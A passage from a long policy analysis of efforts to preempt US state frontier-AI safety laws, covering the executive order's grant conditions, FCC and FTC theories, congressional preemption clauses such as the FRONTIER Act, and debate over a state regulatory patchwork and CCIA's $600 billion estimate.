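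Listing a state law as onerous would not weaken it in court, because a judge would still ask which federal rule displaced it. But the order makes states with listed laws ineligible for some federal money, and the FCC's deadline is counted from the day the list appears.

The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for publishing the list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the list, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement were all still unpublished on 24 April. Commerce does not appear to have published the list since. The delay may help the administration, because a state could challenge a published list, or at least the loss of money that followed from it, but has little to challenge in court while the threat remains vague.

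### Broadband money

In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which gives the states about $42 billion to extend fast internet to places without it. The Trump administration changed the rules in 2025 to favour cheaper networks, which left about $21 billion unspent. The order directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the programme, to withhold this money from states with listed AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

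Federal law may not give a US president much power to set conditions on grants without a statute. Congress can attach conditions to grants, and in *South Dakota v Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let it withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But a condition has to be clear before a state accepts the money and has to relate to the purpose of the grant. Because the spending power belongs to Congress, an agency that adds a condition has to find its authority in the statute. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to deny grants to cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against him the next year because Congress had not authorised the condition.

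The BEAD statute does not mention AI. It lists what states may spend the money on and lets NTIA approve other uses that serve the programme's goals. The agency's lawyers would have to argue that this discretion extends to a state's unrelated laws. The order addresses relevance by requiring NTIA to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects. That link is hard to see, because a rule about how a laboratory in San Francisco reports incidents does not make a cable or a satellite dish more expensive for a household in rural Montana.

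Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the BEAD programme, wrote to NTIA on 10 March that executive orders "do not supersede federal law" and do not let the agency impound money that Congress had appropriated (Community Networks, *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*). The administration holds that states have no automatic claim to savings that its own reforms produced. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators in February that the money would go to the states, and in April he promised guidance within two months (Community Networks, *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'*, 2026).

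NTIA had already postponed its guidance in March, saying it needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September it opened part of the money to a new round of bidding for places that earlier rounds had missed, and left other uses to a future update (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of that month, the states were still waiting to hear how they could use all of it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

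Grant conditions can still have an effect, as a dispute in California shows. Advocacy groups urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion in broadband money because they feared the terms would override state regulations. In November, a letter from the state's utilities regulator did not sway NTIA (Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). A state that accepts the money has agreed to its terms, which puts it in a weaker position than a state that Washington has tried to command.

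The order also told every agency to look for discretionary grants it could refuse to states with conflicting AI laws. A state that had already passed such a law could qualify by signing a binding promise not to enforce it during the grant. If this worked, the sample law would remain law but go unenforced. A private developer would have to win a lawsuit to force a state into that position.

### The communications regulator

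A federal agency can act, and can override state law, only with power that Congress has given it. The Supreme Court held this in 1986, when it stopped the FCC from overriding state rules on how telephone companies accounted for the depreciation of their equipment.

The FCC ran into the limit more recently. In 2017 it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and tried to forbid the states from adopting their own. It justified the repeal by deciding that its strongest powers did not apply to broadband. In *Mozilla v FCC* (2019) a federal appeals court upheld the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules, and California kept its net neutrality law. The court reasoned that an agency without authority to regulate a subject also lacks authority to preempt state law on it.

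In his order, Trump asks the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order most directly threatens SB 53 and the sample law. However, the FCC's powers come from the Communications Act of 1934, which covers communication by wire and radio. A claim that the Act covers chatbots would have the same weakness as the Indian government's communications argument about online gaming, since nearly every business now uses wire and radio networks. A safety framework is even further from the statute, since it concerns what engineers do before anyone connects to the model. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret statutes themselves, where they once deferred to an agency's reasonable reading.

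State attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, wrote to the FCC soon after the order to argue that it lacks authority to preempt state AI laws, according to the National Law Review. The FCC could reply that uniform rules help new communications services grow, a goal Congress has endorsed, but *Mozilla* suggests that a goal is not enough without a grant of power. The FCC's 90 days do not begin until Commerce publishes a list, although the FCC could open a proceeding earlier.

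### The trade regulator's theory of deception

The FTC has stronger legal authority, because Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it pursue unfair or deceptive practices in nearly any business. On 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, it issued a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Both voting commissioners approved the request for comments.

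The FTC argues that people expect an AI system to give accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly steers the system towards another objective, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving them. It concludes that if a state law makes the company do this, the law conflicts with Section 5, and federal law "impliedly" preempts it to the extent of the conflict. Its example is Colorado's law, which it said appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. It took the same view of that law's narrower replacement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the draft leaves out ordinary "hallucinations", the errors that models make because of technical limits.

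Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the agency wanted to hear about the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends. The concern has some basis, because people who rely on a chatbot usually cannot tell whether someone has tuned it to favour one side.

The step from finding deception to preempting state law is much weaker. Section 5 does not expressly preempt any state law, as the FTC accepts. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, had argued in March 2026 that courts have long let state consumer laws stand unless they truly cannot coexist with Section 5. The FTC's own advice makes coexistence easy. A company can avoid deceiving users by repeatedly and clearly disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they expect, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*. If a state required the maker of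 a hiring tool to correct it for bias, the maker could obey both governments by correcting the tool and telling its customers.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also objects to the first step. The centre, which speaks for low-income consumers, says the FTC wrongly assumes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. A hiring tool that marks down graduates of women's colleges, for example, has probably copied past decisions, and correcting it could improve its predictions. The FTC may be right in other cases, because a rule that equalises results between groups can reduce accuracy when the groups differ in whatever the tool is trying to predict.

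Civil liberties groups also criticized the draft statement. The digital rights group EFF (2026), writing with others, argued that it would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would let officials pressure developers informally. ACLU (2026) called it a "thinly veiled attempt" to preempt state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that the FTC was bypassing the legislative process. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption also doubted the statement would work in practice. Moriarty (2026) argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the FTC's reasoning covers companies' claims about their models but not the models' outputs.

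Comments on the FTC's proposed policy statement closed on 31 July, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Adoption would have limited legal effect, because a policy statement explains how an agency intends to use its powers and does not bind judges. In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the drug regulator's written opinion that federal law preempted state lawsuits, partly because the agency had not let the states comment on it. The FTC, by contrast, has asked for comments. It can also make binding trade rules, which may override conflicting state laws, but the procedure Congress requires usually takes years.

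The statement would pose little danger to the sample law even if the FTC's theory were right. The law does not require developers to change any of their models' answers, and publishing a safety framework deceives nobody as long as the developer follows it.

### Pressure on state legislators

The administration has had more effect on pending state bills than on enacted state laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators in writing that it opposed House Bill 286, which would have made frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The bill did not pass. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed AI protections for children and consumers, and the state Senate passed a version of them. The House did not take up the bill, and its leaders preferred to leave the subject to the federal government. Bills in Tennessee and Missouri came under similar pressure.

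Republicans control the legislatures of all four states, and their members have political rather than constitutional reasons to listen to a Republican president. The unfinished broadband conditions gave them another reason, since they could not know whether voting for an AI bill would cost their state money. The administration's supporters see this as ordinary politics, in which a president asks members of his party not to complicate a national plan. Critics answer that no national plan had passed, so the states were giving up their own rules for nothing.

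The order deterred few people elsewhere. New York and Illinois, where Democrats govern, later enacted their frontier safety laws. Utah's bill, the closest of the four to the sample law, failed without any court deciding whether a state may pass such a law.

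## Drafting the line between national and state AI rules

If Congress passes a clause that displaces state AI laws, it can do most of what the president could only threaten in his executive order. Since May 2025, members of Congress have proposed four main versions of that clause, each leaving more room for state law than the last.

### What a preemption clause has to settle

Whoever drafts a preemption clause must choose between a floor and a ceiling. The federal minimum wage, $7.25 an hour since 2009, is a floor, and most states require more. Federal law on medical devices is a ceiling because it forbids state requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. Congress can also block state rules while imposing almost none of its own, as it did when it deregulated air fares in 1978.

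A federal preemption clause has to name the subject that states may no longer regulate. Bullock argued in 2025 that this subject should be about as broad as the federal rules that replace the state ones. He also thought Congress should settle its scope gradually, since a few years after the first flight nobody could have worked out who should control airport noise.

Many drafters put the boundary between development (building and training a model) and deployment (putting it to use). Training serves the whole country at once, while most uses are local. But the two stages overlap. Companies keep adjusting models after release, and sometimes only the developer can meet a rule about a model's output, by changing how it trains the model.

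A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal law leaves in force. It helps judges decide doubtful cases, but it can't list every law, and a company may argue that any law left off the list is preempted.

Congress can also set an end date for the preemption. Ball (2025), who had advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed this in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model statute that pairs federal transparency duties with a three-year "national learning period". An end date protects the states less than it seems to, because Congress can extend the preemption. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

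### Murphy v NCAA

Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not order a state legislature to pass a law or refrain from passing one. In 1992 it barred most states from authorising sports betting, without making the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey repealed its ban at casinos and racetracks, and the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) and the professional leagues sued. In *Murphy v NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down the federal law. Justice Alito wrote that it was "as if federal officers were installed in state legislative chambers" to stop legislators from voting.

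Alito wrote that a federal provision validly preempts state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and is best read as a rule for private parties. The Airline Deregulation Act meets both conditions. Although it forbids states to "enact or enforce" certain laws, its effect is to give airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes. The sports betting law gave private parties no such right.

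An AI clause should therefore be valid if a court can read it as giving developers a right to build or sell models free of certain state duties. That reading is easiest when the same statute also regulates the developers. It is harder when the statute only bans state AI laws, though the airline precedent suggests that Congress may leave an industry mostly unregulated. Even a valid clause that forbids states to "adopt" AI laws cannot stop a legislature from passing them. It can only make those laws unenforceable against the companies it protects.

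### Three state laws as tests

The first test case is the sample law. The second is the image rule, which requires companies that make image-generating models to block sexual images of minors. The third is a state version of the hiring law from the discussion of Canada. It requires companies to test their screening software for bias.

| | Sample law | Image rule | Hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House version (May 2025) | Falls | Falls, unless breaking it is a crime | Falls |
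| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Falls, at least in part | Depends on whether it governs training or use | Stands for employers |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Falls, if its duties are "new" | Stands | Stands |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Stands where it is more protective | Probably stands | Probably stands |

### The ten-year moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other product, and provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

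All three test laws would have been blocked because they single out AI or automated decisions. A state could have kept the image rule by making a breach a crime. An ordinary ban on hiring discrimination would have stayed in force, but a requirement to test hiring software for discrimination would not.

In the Senate, the moratorium's supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to new broadband money, as Bullock recounts. A late compromise protected state laws on child safety, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. An image company could have used that condition to argue that blocking abusive pictures cost too much.

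On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That November, Republicans tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. By then, Bullock thought, any new moratorium would need some federal AI rules alongside it, because a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

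### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such rules on 4 June 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits. In exchange, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years.

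The draft's definition of development, quoted in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), covered what a developer does to a model "prior to its deployment", including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

Trahan's office sorted state laws into three groups in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois by writing similar duties into national law. It would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes model developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. It would preserve rules on deployment, product liability law, and general laws on subjects such as civil rights, labour,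 privacy and child sexual abuse material.

These labels describe what would replace each state law. SB 53 and AB 2013 would have become equally unenforceable in state court. The line is also hard to apply to watermarking, because a company adds a watermark when someone uses its product, which looks like deployment.

The sample law's safety framework falls on the development side, since it governs how a company tests models before release. The duty to report incidents is less clear. The theft of an unreleased model's weights happens before deployment, but if a model already on sale helps someone build a weapon, a state could argue that it is regulating what happened after deployment and that its reporting rule survives. Trahan's office evidently expected all of SB 53 to be preempted, but the definition does not clearly support that.

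Whether the image rule regulates development or deployment depends on how a state writes it. It regulates development if it requires keeping abusive images out of the training data or testing the model before release, and deployment if it requires the company running the service to block such images when users request them. Companies might need to do both to meet the same goal. The preserved laws on child sexual abuse material would not settle the question, because the office listed them as laws that apply generally, and the image rule applies only to AI.

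Employers would still have to obey the hiring law, since they use software that someone else has built. If the state extended the duty to the software's maker by requiring tests before the first sale, the maker could argue that this regulated development. The clause covered "any" AI model, so it protected makers of hiring tools as well as frontier laboratories.

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where the line between development and deployment falls. Bullock noted that no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so judges would have no precedent for interpreting them. He doubted that a court would read the phrase as covering only the three frontier safety laws, as some commentators had. He thought exchanging those three laws for strong federal duties would be "a very reasonable compromise", but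 that the wider clause made the draft worse than no bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, after seven weeks of comments. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the federal duties for developers and adds a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a dangerous model. In its preemption clause, the line between development and deployment gives way to a list of three functions:

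- disclosing information about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them;
- audits and other checks by outsiders;
- reporting safety incidents to a government.

Under section 9(b), no state may adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The bill has no expiry date.

"New" could mean at least two things. If it means new since the federal act, the clause displaces only later laws, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois remain in force. If it means additional to the federal duties, all three could be displaced. The clause bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which slightly favours the second reading. So does the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, which names the three laws as the clause's target. Published interpretations differ. *The FRONTIER Act barely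 creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bar on passing new state laws, while *Congress moves at tech pace* treats the existing ones as displaced.

A court would give the sponsors' summary little weight because Congress would vote only on the bill. States might also lose the usual presumption against preemption, since the Supreme Court said in 2016 that it does not apply where a statute has an express preemption clause. Illinois is a harder case because its audit duty begins only in 2028. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, a developer could argue that the duty was new even though the state law predated the federal one.

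The word "substantive" is also a problem. New York's demand for a copy of each federal incident report may be merely procedural, but the clause expressly covers reports "to any State".

The sample law's duties to publish a framework and report incidents clearly fall within the three functions. As a result, neither government would require some large developers to publish a framework. One example is a developer that has trained a model above the computing threshold, had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $800 million on AI over the past three years. It is a large developer under the sample law, where size depends only on revenue, but the state could not make it publish a framework. The federal duty to publish one would not cover it either, because that duty applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The company would still have to report incidents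 to the federal government and publish a short report when it released a model.

The clause also has a gap in the other direction. It covers disclosing, auditing and reporting, but it does not mention rules on what developers must do to make a model safe. A state could not require an outsider to certify a model before release, because certification is on the list, but the clause would not obviously stop a state from banning the release of a model known to be able to help build a biological weapon. Developers would have to argue that state bans like this one obstruct the federal scheme, as Honda argued about airbags. The bill also makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe, but this limit does not mention governors. The sponsors have thus expressly banned the less restrictive state rules and left the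 courts to decide on the more restrictive ones, which is probably not what either sponsor wanted.

The image rule is not preempted. It does not concern catastrophic risk, and the savings clause protects laws that shield minors from harm by AI systems, including rules on sexually explicit content. Unlike the savings clause for deployment, this one has no condition about developers.

The hiring law also stands, though the savings clause could cause confusion. It lets states regulate those who use AI "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" concerning development, training, evaluation or release. A company that sells hiring software might cite those words to challenge a state requirement that it test its product. The better reading is that a savings clause only preserves laws, and the main clause does not cover bias. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but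 Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety advocacy group, raised a related worry that the bill might displace consumer protection laws. A sentence limiting preemption to the three functions would remove most of the doubt.

### Turning the ceiling into a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a revised summary of the bill that replaces the clause with "floor preemption". Under this approach, state laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. Targeted News Service reported that she promised to release the full text later, but she had not done so by 29 November.

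The change would answer the main objection to the July bill, but it would then matter more how courts decide whether a state law is more protective. The sample law is stricter than the July bill in one respect, because it makes the $600 million company publish a framework. It is weaker in others, because it requires no audits and makes developers report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, while the July bill makes them report any loss of control. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, the sample law would probably be preempted. If it compared them duty by duty, the publication rule would stand for the companies that the federal rule leaves out, but the reporting rule might be preempted.

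Some state and federal duties can't be ranked by how well they protect the public. For example, a state might require developers to publish the full results of tests for dangerous capabilities, while a federal act lets them redact details for public safety. The state rule would let outside scientists check more, but it might also help an attacker.

Unless the new text provides otherwise, judges will decide these questions one lawsuit at a time. Congress has used other methods. Under a 1999 law on financial privacy, a federal agency decides whether a state law gives more protection than the national one. The federal rules on medical privacy define when a state law is "more stringent". For AI, the natural agency to make that decision would be the new office for AI security that the bill creates in the Commerce Department. But an administration that disliked state AI laws could then find that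 few of them were stricter, so a definition in the statute would protect the states better.

A federal floor would not protect every stricter state law either. The federal statute in the airbag case had a savings clause for lawsuits, but Honda still won. If Congress let developers redact test results because publishing them was dangerous, a state rule requiring publication could be preempted in the same way. To prevent this, the act would have to specify that its standards are minimums and that a stricter state rule does not frustrate its purposes.

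### Who wants which line

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for the light national standard that the president's order sought. According to Axios, it has been sceptical of strict duties on companies, so the federal half of the bargain is as much of a problem for it as the floor. It has nonetheless become more willing to intervene itself. Bullock says that on 12 June the administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He argues that the episode shows why Congress should write a proper procedure. Companies might welcome one too, since the July bill would give them a hearing, a right to appeal in court and, in most cases, notice.

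Industry groups mostly want a ceiling. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. In May the CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill because of the risk of fragmented regulation, but he signed it. Congressman Jay Obernolte also wants a ceiling. His office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* describes the July bill as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A floor would not achieve this, because any state could add to it, but it would give companies one federal definition of a frontier model and one set of basic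 duties.

State lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties helped defeat the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. They object to losing power regardless of party. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

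Safety and consumer groups disagree about how much federal oversight would justify preempting state laws. ARI's leader, Brad Carson, complained that the June draft turned a state floor into a federal ceiling (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' commission on AI also found the draft inadequate. The July bill won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, and Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" while still wanting changes, according to Capitol Releases.

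ARI remained opposed to parts of the July bill. It argued that preemption would begin at once, while a market of qualified auditors might take years to develop. The bill also gives whistleblowers no protection, unlike the June draft. Congress could address these objections by delaying the preemption of each state duty until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect, but none of the published texts does this. Without such a delay, SB 53's publication duty could end a year before its replacement took effect, because the July bill would give companies a year to publish their federal frameworks.

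### Prospects in the next Congress

H.R. 9925 is still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless the House and Senate pass it first, it will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Stan reports that senators have also drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would limit state laws.

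Democrats will control the House, which makes a broad moratorium very unlikely to pass there. Trahan argued on 1 December that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterm elections and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them (Targeted News Service). But a bill that sets only minimum federal standards would, in practice, need 60 votes in the Senate. It would then need the signature of a president who wants to override state laws, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to pass it over his veto.

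The most likely compromise is a ceiling limited to the duties in the three frontier safety laws, with strong federal duties and an expiry date. Each side would get something it has asked for, but Trahan's revision in November suggests that House Democrats now think they can get more by waiting. Delay also helps the states, because New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins, so a ceiling would now cancel rules that developers had already begun to follow.

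## The risks of many separate overseers

From 1 January 2027, a company that trains a frontier model and sells it across the United States will answer to regulators in California, New York and Illinois, and other states may follow. Industry groups call this a patchwork, a word that covers several problems. A company may have to file the same report many times or work with conflicting definitions. State regulators may lack the staff to judge technical evidence, and each may see too few incidents to notice a pattern. Weak rules in one state may lead to harm in neighbouring states, and a large state with strict rules may in effect set policy for the whole country. The evidence is much better for some of these problems than for others.

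### Bills, laws and duties

Arguments about the patchwork of state AI laws often begin with a count of bills. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, up to 10 July, and 131 that they enacted, or about one in nine. For the full year, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills and 144 laws, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. In 2026, legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) from Engine, which represents start-ups.

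Few state AI laws bind developers. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, from 12 states, placed specific duties on developers or on companies that deploy AI. The institute was arguing against the patchwork claim, so it may have counted strictly, but even four times as many would be less than half of the laws. Frontier safety laws are rarer. The 131 laws CCIA counted include none, because its data predate SB 53 by more than two months, and the 144 MultiState counted include at most two.

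The number of AI laws a state has enacted is also a poor measure of regulatory burden. In CCIA's table, North Dakota had enacted ten by July 2025 and California three, but the industry is no more worried about North Dakota than about California.

### The three frontier laws compared

Lawyers disagree about whether the three frontier laws amount to a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's act as "another unique state standard". Both descriptions are fair, because the laws agree on almost everything a company must publish and differ mostly in how it must deal with each regulator.

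This table draws on the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's act. It leaves out the deadlines, audits and penalties compared earlier.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk and critical safety incident | Same definitions | Same definitions | Same definitions |
| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics |
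| Report on releasing a model | Seven facts, plus four summaries from large developers | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Developers pay for supervision | No | Yes, large developers share the cost | Yes, large developers share the cost |
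| Regulator may add reporting duties | No | Yes | No |

This agreement is partly deliberate. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the first version of the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature rewrote it to follow SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine recounts. California and New York now require identical frameworks and release reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

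Future state AI laws may differ more from one another. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes frontier AI bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that added a separate plan for protecting children. A Michigan bill resembled the original RAISE Act, which New York later rewrote.

### Duplicate filings and conflicting definitions

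A large developer can publish one framework and one release report for all three states, but it must file separately with each, because each accepts a federal rule, but not another state's, as a substitute for its own reporting duty. From 2028 it will normally send 12 summaries of internal risks a year, where a single regulator would receive four. It will have to report each incident to four offices, because Illinois requires two copies. If all fifty states copied the duty, it would send 200 summaries a year.

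These documents are mostly copies of one another, so the extra work is largely clerical. If it took ten full-time staff at $300,000 each, it would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

Smaller companies have a stronger complaint, although they are exempt from the heaviest duties on frontier AI. For example, every state requires companies to tell people when someone steals their personal information, and Congress has never replaced these laws with a general federal one. States define personal information differently and set different deadlines, so an online shop that loses its customer records may have to pay a lawyer to compare dozens of statutes.

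Researchers have warned that inconsistent definitions in states' chatbot laws could make compliance harder and draw attention away from safeguards against known risks to children, according to StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns*. Definitions matter more in these laws than in frontier AI laws because a company may have to change its product. If one state's "companion chatbot" includes a homework tutor and another's does not, the maker needs either two versions of the tutor or one that satisfies the broader law.

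### Small regulators and scattered reports

The three frontier laws require little technical judgement from regulators, because each developer writes its own safety rules. But someone still has to decide whether the developer followed them, which can mean judging whether a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons was any good. Few people can do this, and the developers employ many of them. Three state offices would compete for the rest, and each would review the same documents.

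Illinois leaves much of the work to private auditors. Both Illinois and New York can charge large developers for the cost of supervision, but SB 53 has no such fee. A national office could also be short of staff. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce it, the June draft in Congress would be "just words on paper". With a single office, the country would need only one team of experts, but Congress might not pay for them.

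There is no public record yet of how well the states handle incident reports. California's emergency office must give the legislature its first anonymised summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

Other industries have faced the danger that nobody sees the whole pattern. In 1999 Ford began replacing Firestone tyres on its vehicles in Saudi Arabia because the treads were coming off, but it did not have to tell American regulators. They opened an investigation in May 2000 and eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the United States. Congress then required manufacturers to report foreign recalls.

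This example fits frontier developers badly, because a company that sells in every state has to send the same incident report to each state with a frontier law, so each office should see nearly the whole record. The gaps are in reports from other people, since a worried employee or member of the public may write to only one state. California's reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. Illinois's law has nearly the same wording. Only New York's act, which allows sharing with "other governmental entities", clearly allows sharing with another state.

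Scattered complaints are a bigger problem for everyday uses of AI, where each state's regulator hears only from that state's residents. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected older applicants, three complaints to each of twenty state regulators might not worry any of them, but sixty complaints to one regulator probably would.

### Harm that crosses state lines

A state has less reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on its neighbours. Air pollution is the classic case. After 1970, federal law required each state to meet air quality standards, and power companies responded by building taller chimneys that carried the smoke elsewhere. The number of chimneys over 500 feet nationwide rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985. Rivers show a similar, smaller effect. The economist Hilary Sigman found in 2005 that water quality was about 4 per cent worse downstream of states that ran their own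 pollution permit programmes.

An AI disaster could do harm far beyond the state where it began. Utah has about 1 per cent of the American population, so it would suffer about 1 per cent of the harm from a disaster that struck the country evenly, while keeping the jobs from any laboratory it attracted. A legislator there could sensibly prefer weak rules. Even a cautious state would tend to do too little, because most of the people its rules protected would live elsewhere.

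A developer gains little by moving to a lax state if it still wants customers in strict ones. New York's act, for example, covers any frontier model deployed there, wherever the company trained it. But courts would probably not let a distant state regulate a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. The laboratory's home state may therefore be the only state overseeing unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

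### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA expects preemption to save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. The association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that figure by adding two sums.

The smaller sum, $39 billion, comes from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He used CCIA's own finding that AI makes its users 15 per cent more productive at work, and assumed that preemption would increase AI use among contractors by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 3 per cent, which would save the government $39 billion if contractors passed on the whole gain in lower prices.

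The larger sum, $561 billion, is extra federal tax revenue. Forecasters at the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton had estimated that AI would raise national output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. Wagener spread that gain over the decade, which came to about $3.2 trillion of extra output, and counted 17.3 per cent of it as tax.

Wagener wrongly credited preemption with the entire gain that Penn Wharton estimated for AI. His table compares output "with federal preemption" with a forecast that leaves out the AI gain, as though state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to the economy. In the text, he claims only that adoption would "likely slow significantly". The extra tax revenue from preemption would be $112 billion if state laws held back a fifth of the gain, and $28 billion if they held back a twentieth.

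The entire $600 billion therefore depends on assumptions about faster adoption. Neither sum includes companies' savings on lawyers and paperwork, the most direct costs of fragmentation. The calculation also doesn't use the number or content of state laws, so the result would be the same if the states had enacted 13 AI laws instead of 131.

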